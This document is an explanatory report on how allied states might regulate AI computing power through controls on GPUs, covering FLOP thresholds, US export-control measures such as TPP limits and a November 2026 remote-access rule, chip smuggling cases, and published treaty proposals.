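# Allied treaties to regulate AI computing power through controls on GPUs

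## Chips, computing power and the idea of an allied accord

In an allied accord on AI chips, friendly states would agree on shared rules for using the processors that build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and would enforce those rules partly through the processors themselves. This raises the questions of whether the states could agree on the rules and whether they could enforce them at the chip level. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of such a treaty.

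Governments have so far produced appeals and declarations. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI systems and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 1 December, European Union ministers were still asking for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. The closest allies have come to an accord is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which ten states signed under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains. The signatories promised to guard sensitive technology against theft and illicit transfer, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, but the reported text does not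 address how they use the chips they already hold. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration.

Scholars have proposed going further. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys their proposals, including Haydn Belfield's plan for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and places all of them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish three things such an agreement needs: rules that the parties accept, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. The rules must also apply to some quantity, which for AI chips is the amount of arithmetic they perform.

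### Measuring the work of AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the calculations used in AI. Most derive from the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began using GPUs to train artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers now connect thousands of accelerators in a cluster, which is usually in one data centre and uses a lot of electricity.

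A neural network goes through two phases, development and deployment. In development, its makers design it, then train it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting its weights until it performs well. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In deployment, the finished model answers questions, writes code or performs other tasks, often with many copies running at once. The same accelerators can be used in both phases, so inspecting the hardware does not show which one is under way.

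The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for non-whole numbers. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second. The total for a job follows from four quantities:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

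A cluster of 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, assuming round figures of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip's peak speed and 40% for utilisation. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The cluster would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Ten times as many chips would cut both times to a tenth if utilisation stayed the same.

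A chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers, so a legal limit in FLOP has to state which number format counts. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI compares chips on their 8-bit operations where they support them, and expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated capacity.

The example cluster of 10,000 chips is small by this measure. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The cluster is well under a thousandth of either total. It would need roughly 10 megawatts of power, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

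### Thresholds already in law

The figure of 10^25 comes from the European Union's AI Act, which uses it as a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents.

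In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report when they trained models above a set amount of compute. It also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

The European rule counted the total operations used to train a model, in FLOP, while the American cluster rule measured a machine's peak speed, in FLOP per second, regardless of how its owner used it. The 10,000-chip cluster above has a combined peak of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the American threshold, so the cluster rule would not have covered it. Yet it could train a model past the European threshold in a month. States that wanted a common standard would have to choose one measure or combine the two, and their choice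 would determine which data centres the standard covered.

They would also have to keep the number current. Ansari notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed line that once singled out a few exceptional systems soon takes in many ordinary ones. The AI Act allows for updates but contains no formula for making them, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the line to 10^26. (Pressure also comes from the opposite direction, since better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires.)

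Ansari's more serious finding for an accord is that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up an independent technical way to check that developers report their compute correctly and disclose every relevant training run. The EU and the US order both relied on developers' own figures, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary cooperation. A government may tolerate this at home, where it can subpoena a company's records. It has no such power over a company in another country in the accord, which is one reason proposals for international rules focus on hardware.

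### Why the chip is a candidate for regulation

AI development draws on data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost, while compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on this difference. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a large power supply. Access to them is excludable because sellers can decline to ship chips and data centres can refuse customers. Compute is also quantifiable, and a small number of firms control its production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, repeats these points in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* and adds that developers cannot do without compute, because training the most capable models takes huge amounts of it.

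Compute may be harder to measure than Sastry and colleagues suggest. They write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but Ansari finds that nobody yet verifies it. An inspector can count the chips in a building and look up their peak speed, but the formula also includes utilisation and running time, which depend on how the operator used the chips and leave no mark on them that an outsider can read afterwards.

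A regulator who knows only the number and type of chips in a cluster can still work out the most computation it could do in a given time, and so rule out anything larger. Even at 100% utilisation, the example cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Finding out whether the operator actually ran a computation that was within the cluster's capacity is harder and requires evidence from inside the data centre or from the chips.

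Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised systems, including some military ones, could pose major risks with little compute, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. An accord built on chips would therefore suit large general-purpose systems, and other laws would be needed to cover the rest.

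### A supply chain with few hands

An allied accord depends most on the argument from concentration, which implies that a handful of governments could regulate nearly every new chip at its source. American companies lead in design. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators, as does Huawei in China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the American designs and, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

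There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to an accelerator fast enough to keep it from idling.

Recent market figures support this. TSMC took 70.4% of contract chipmaking revenue in the last quarter of 2025, against 7.1% for Samsung and 5.2% for China's SMIC, according to the TrendForce table in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). These figures also cover chips for phones, cars and appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI accelerator production.

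Chip manufacturing is concentrated today, but there are signs of change, and an accord could not assume that the concentration will last. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought devices of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. These were processors for personal computers and phones, and neither firm has shown that it could replace TSMC in making AI chips at volume. SMIC narrowed its revenue gap with Samsung in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

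The concentrated supply chain also makes a few governments essential to an accord. An accord would have no control over lithography without the Netherlands and little control over manufacture without Taiwan. Neither was among the ten signatories in San Francisco, although US officials expected the Netherlands to sign within days.

### Owning a chip, hosting it and using it

A company may own a chip that is located in another country and used by a third party for computing.

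Suppose an American cloud company owns a cluster in a Gulf state and rents it over the network to a developer in Europe, an arrangement that lawyers and officials call remote access. A rule on possession limits who may buy or hold the chips, and the American owner complies with it. A rule on location limits where the chips may be kept, and the Gulf state may be an approved destination. Neither rule applies to the European developer, who never possesses a chip and may train whatever the rental contract permits. Only a rule on use, covering who computes and what they compute, would apply to the developer.

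Renting chips this way is normal among leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers, mostly train and run their models on chips rented from cloud companies, Epoch AI reports. A register of chip owners would list Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon, but would show little of what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. It also would not show where the chips were, since American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad.

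Most existing rules first covered who holds chips and where they are, because export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad, apply naturally to objects that cross a border. Rules are now beginning to cover how chips are used. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had pointed out that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and so avoid any check that depends on tracing shipments or locating hardware.

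The three kinds of rule, on possession, location and use, require different checks by governments. Customs papers and sales records can largely establish who possesses a chip. Governments must check location repeatedly, because a chip can move after its sale. Use is the most intrusive to verify, because the evidence is in a company's computing jobs, which may contain its trade secrets or a state's military secrets. An accord of the kind considered here aims to regulate use, and has to rely on knowledge of possession and location to do so.

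### What changes when the parties are allies

Much of the writing on international AI agreements is about agreements between rivals, above all the United States and China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that verification between rivals would require hardware that can detect and respond to tampering, and joint audits to show that no party has hidden a backdoor in the components. Experts disagree widely about whether this is feasible. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it cannot be done.

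Verification is easier among allies than between rivals because allies already share intelligence and suppliers, and one member can plausibly admit another's inspectors to a data centre. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary that governance hardware might face: commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. An allied accord would mostly have to restrain firms that want to save time or money, whereas a pact between rivals has to withstand a state with its own chip laboratories. Modest technical checks may therefore be enough for allies. Allies also have less need of elaborate hardware because inspectors can do a good deal with ordinary audits where they are welcome. The case for chip-level enforcement among allies must therefore rest on what audits do badly, such as tracking chips that change hands or monitoring thousands of jobs on rented chips at once.

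The members would have very unequal power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. The United States also depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, each of which could do serious damage by withholding what it makes, but most other allies would join chiefly as hosts and customers. Their role as hosts is insecure. At a press briefing on 20 November, President Trump said that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He may not carry this out, but if he did, allies would have fewer chips on their own soil to regulate and would depend more on access to American ones.

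China, which is outside the allied group, has its own chip designers and manufacturers. Its foreign ministry opposes what it calls closed, exclusive groupings, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government has given details.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. That is about a million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used above, a million such chips working together would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three days. These chips could not all work together because they are scattered among many owners, and the rated speed of Huawei's chips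 may overstate their performance. But a tenth of them in one cluster would need only a month. Allies could hold their own companies to a standard and slow the flow of new chips to everyone else, but an agreement among themselves could not keep the rest of the world below any threshold now in law.

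## Chip export controls and what they leave unregulated

Export controls are the main binding rules on where AI chips go, so allies that wanted to regulate these chips together would start from them. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China.

### How a chip control works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips fall under the code 3A090 on that list, and computers built around them under 4A090. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the United States combines its list with three other kinds of control. End-user controls restrict sales to particular parties, chiefly those on the Entity List, which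 includes Huawei. End-use controls restrict otherwise uncontrolled items when the buyer wants them for certain purposes, such as making advanced chips. Services controls restrict the help that Americans and American firms may give, even when no listed item changes hands.

Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

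TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same total processing performance (TPP) for both formats, 15,840 (1,980 × 8 or 990 × 16). A TPP limit therefore largely avoids the need to specify a number format, which a limit in plain FLOP leaves open. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure.

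BIS needed two attempts to find a workable measure. Its October 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. According to CSIS, BIS later judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800, which remained legal to sell to China until October 2023. That month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced connection speed with performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Without the density measure, a seller could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The revision also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had used firms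 elsewhere as intermediaries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has usually reviewed licence applications for China under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement works as a ban. In January 2026 BIS relaxed this policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of these sales if the exporter meets several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, though it need only test a sample of the chips. The conditions also cover how the chips are used, at least on paper. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant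 must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The exporter must check the buyer against the Entity List and follow up any sign that the chips will go elsewhere. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. If American courts cannot reach a foreign firm, BIS can still cut off its supplies by adding it to the Entity List.

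### Goods made outside the United States

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia go from Taiwan to data centres in other countries without entering the United States, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they are made with equipment that is.

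If TSMC makes an AI chip on a production line that includes American machines and ships it to a server builder in Malaysia, both that shipment and a later resale may need a US licence. The chip also remains subject to US law after someone builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the foreign direct product rule several times. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin integrated circuit. Because a circuit made on American machines counts as American, CSIS concludes that the definition covers effectively every chip in the world.

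The same revision covered South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even when sold from South Korea. South Korea could gain a future exemption by adopting equivalent controls. The United States can therefore press an ally to align its law without negotiating a treaty. This makes a treaty less necessary for the United States, but gives its allies a reason to seek one that limits this power.

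### From COCOM to the Diffusion Framework

Allies have coordinated export controls before. In 1949 the United States and its Western European partners set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. A member that wanted an exception for a listed item needed the consent of all the others.

COCOM was based on an informal understanding and could not punish violations. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine under Japanese law, and the US Congress imposed separate sanctions.

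COCOM ended in 1994, and two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of its work. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members, which include Russia, set common control lists by consensus, and each then decides for itself which exports to license. Its founding document rules out controls directed against any state or group of states.

CSIS considers the Wassenaar Arrangement's process for adding controls far too slow for AI. Members can usually add items only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions. At the pace Ansari reports, the compute behind leading models would double six times in three years, a 64-fold increase. Some like-minded members have tried to bypass Russia by coordinating controls informally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

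The United States imposed the chip controls of October 2022 alone, outside any international body. It then reportedly reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make essential chipmaking equipment. Each government kept its own law, and the Dutch and Japanese measures covered equipment but not the rental or use of AI chips.

In January 2025, under the departing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the first tier consisted of eighteen close allies and partners, whose companies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under American arms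 embargoes were in the bottom tier and faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, with a cap on the computing power they could import, usually 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Poland and several other EU members were in the middle tier, although they share a single market with first-tier Germany and France.

The Framework's conditions for data centres grew out of an earlier scheme. In October 2024, BIS began offering advance approval to foreign data centres after reviewing their customers and security, provided the host government also gave assurances, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) describes. The Framework created two forms of this approval. A "national" validated end user could build within one country's allocation, while a "universal" one could build in many countries,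 subject to limits on where it put its chips. A universal operator from a first-tier country could place no more than 25% of its computing power, measured in aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all its chips), outside the first tier. It also had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, according to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework and not enforce it. Industry had protested, and so had American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the Framework until November 2026.

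| Regime | Who decides | Object | Verification | Reach over use | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | All members by unanimity, with a veto over exceptions | Arms, nuclear and dual-use goods for communist states | National licensing and delivery papers | Slight, through conditions on individual sales | National law only |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | All members by consensus on lists; each member on licences | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, with no target country | Reports between members | Military use in countries under arms embargo | National law only |
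| US chip controls since October 2022, with Dutch and Japanese alignment | Each government separately | US: AI chips, chipmaking equipment and some services. Netherlands and Japan: chipmaking equipment | Exporters' checks, licence records and occasional visits | US: advanced chipmaking and, since November 2026, remote access. Netherlands and Japan: mainly weapons and military uses | National penalties; the US also has the Entity List |
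| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025, never enforced | The United States alone | AI chips worldwide and some model weights | Vetting of data centres and notice of chip movements | Security and access conditions for approved data centres | US penalties and loss of approval |

In content, the Diffusion Framework came closest to an accord. It had a common unit for measuring computing power, national limits, security standards for data centres and a running account of where large operators put their chips. But the United States wrote it alone, and governments in the middle tier had no vote on their own allocations. COCOM gave its members a vote, but its rules hardly covered what buyers did with the goods.

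### What allied law permits

CSIS finds that the allies could copy the American control list but few of the other American powers to control exports.

EU law cannot compel member states to control semiconductor technology that the multilateral regimes leave out, but Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets them control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands relied on Article 9 in June 2023 to require licences for chipmaking equipment. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to control 23 types of such equipment.

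No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. None applies controls on advanced chips to China as a whole, with the partial exception of Taiwan. The EU and its member states have no end-user controls and must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have end-user powers, but narrower ones. Japan's list, for example, contains only parties involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

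Allied end-use controls also cover only weapons and military applications, though the EU's may go further. Allied controls on services have the same limit. The United States has stretched its own law on services by treating help with advanced chipmaking in China as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS found no ally that accepts this interpretation, although South Korea and Taiwan restrict some technical help to China's chip industry under other laws.

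In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A member of an AI accord without extraterritorial powers could likewise lose track of its companies' chips through a foreign subsidiary.

CSIS attributes the difference only partly to law. Japan and the Netherlands used powers they already had, so they could have acted sooner. They announced their controls in March 2023 and began enforcing them in July and September. Chinese firms stockpiled in the interval. They imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. China had also threatened countries that followed Washington. A treaty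 could supply the missing powers, but members would still need to be willing to use them, and a delay between signing and enforcement would again give buyers time to stockpile.

### Smuggling and lawful detours

Buyers have obtained restricted computing power both illegally and through routes that appeared legal. The court cases give some idea of the illegal trade.

A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, prosecutors brought a larger case, which remains unproven, against three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that they schemed to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors also allege that participants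 set up non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

Another case, involving the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, is at an earlier stage. The US government has reportedly wanted to put the firm on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Megaspeed became widely known in November, when a scandal led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign for 11 days. Bloomberg's Eastland describes the Singapore-based company at the centre of the scandal as under investigation for export-control violations, which establishes even less than a charge would.

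Nvidia has maintained that diversion is insignificant. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it, and argued that the newest systems, which weigh nearly two tons, are too big to smuggle. The Texas guilty pleas contradict his claim that there is no evidence. The systems' weight also offers little protection if the smuggler is a commercial buyer using freight shipping and false papers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

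The scale is harder to judge. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, or about 6% of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. That would be a significant addition if most of the servers reached China, but prosecutors have yet to prove how many did, and court cases cover only shipments that were detected.

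Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres were built there to sell computing power to China. Import figures do not distinguish this trade from smuggling, since chips meant for rental and chips meant for onward shipment arrive in the same way.

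For years, BIS guidance encouraged the belief that renting out computing capacity was legal. It held that the export rules did not cover providers, because they sent customers no commodity, software or technology. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud firms that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military or intelligence use, as Mondaq reported. It did not yet require a license for the rentals themselves.

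### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. Reports give different dates for the rule because it came out in stages. BIS announced it on 15 November and filed it for public inspection on 16 November. Under the official notice, it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirm happened on 19 November as scheduled. The rule is "interim final", which means that it already binds companies while BIS takes comments, until 19 January 2027.

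The new requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that serves certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The data centre may be anywhere in the world, including in allied countries. A licence is required when the data centre gives these companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

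The BIS limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s at 15,840 each, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 750 chips would need about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier has a TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the BIS limit. The limit therefore covers clusters far smaller than those the European law is meant to address.

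The 12 million limit applies to the computing power available to restricted customers, so a large data centre can rent them a few hundred chips without a licence. Sites count together if they are linked and work as a single pool, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and stay below the limit. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a finished one.

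BIS also regulates changes after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts providing more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. Data centres that already had such customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue serving them. BIS decides applications case by case.

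A supplier cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask how the chips will be used. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The checks also cover the customers' own customers, so a European developer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can trigger the requirement even though the Chinese company is not on the rental contract.

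BIS exempts computing that companies use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. The data centre's supplier can rely on the exemption only after filing a report. This is one of the few chip export rules that depend on what the chips compute. BIS has set no technical test for the exemption, so the agency has to trust the report or investigate.

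The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in its export system. Host governments have begun to collect data too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

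The legal basis of the remote-access requirement is uncertain. BIS calls the requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the requirement departs from BIS's guidance on cloud computing, and that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

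BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads that phrase to include a data centre whose exclusive or majority remote user is a Chinese company, and it invites firms that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. A firm could reasonably object that BIS had told it the opposite. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China's government says the rule goes against the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders.

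### The bills before Congress

Congress may put some of this into law. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to approve the final package, and President Trump had to sign it. The defence bill had been contentious that summer. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

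The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, the most advanced chip BIS has licensed Nvidia to sell there. Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 under those licences. The bill also contains provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

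Those provisions overlap with the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would extend export-control law to remote access. BIS had supported that bill before issuing its own rule. Eastland does not list it among the three bills in the defence package, so controls on remote access may become law through the AI Overwatch Act without the original bill passing.

The Match Act covers chipmaking machines and would affect allies most. It would further restrict what ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then have to impose the controls extraterritorially. The outcome would therefore be largely settled before the Dutch government negotiated, even though ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier text would have banned companies from servicing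 restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location or inventory.

### What an accord could use and what it would have to add

An accord could reuse much of this system. Exporters already calculate TPP and officials understand it, and aggregate TPP extends the measure to whole data centres. The monthly reports for five countries could be a model for a register of chip sales. Suppliers are also learning to ask data centres who their customers are, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal authority over almost every advanced chip, wherever TSMC sends it.

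All of this depends on decisions made in Washington. In 2026, BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200, placed new licence requirements on five countries and claimed authority over rentals that it had once called exempt. An ally that had built its own law around the Diffusion Framework would have had to start again within months. For the accord to outlast one administration's policy, the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to change the rules, and nothing in its recent conduct suggests that it wants to.

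Export controls also distinguish between users by nationality. BIS checks whether a customer has its headquarters or parent company in China, but not whether a British or American company is training a model that has passed 10^26 FLOP or has tested that model for dangerous capabilities. Chips that an American firm buys and uses at home are never exported. The rules can therefore keep computing power from outsiders, but they leave members' conduct, which a shared standard is supposed to cover, to other laws.

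Compliance checks are weakest after chips are delivered. Under the H200 rule, an American laboratory measures chips before they leave the country and has no role afterwards. Under the remote-access rule, the duty continues after delivery, but the evidence is a data centre's own account of its customers, which goes to a supplier that wants to make the sale. BIS officers can visit a site, but if the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the servers they count may be replicas. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report where chips are, but location alone does not show who is using them.

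Allied governments would also need new domestic laws. Their end-use laws mostly concern weapons and military applications, so a Dutch or Japanese ministry could license the sale of a chip or a chipmaking machine and still have no authority under export law over an ordinary commercial training run. The new laws would have to let governments set conditions on data centres, inspect them and penalise operators, including those whose chips never crossed a border after the accord took effect.

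## What members would promise and what they would get

A government that passed such laws would give up some freedom in how it governs its own AI industry and expect something in return. Three published proposals describe such an exchange, and in each, access to chips is a large part of what members get.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced ("frontier") AI, share its benefits with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting either effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that follow common safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,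 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. Its draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

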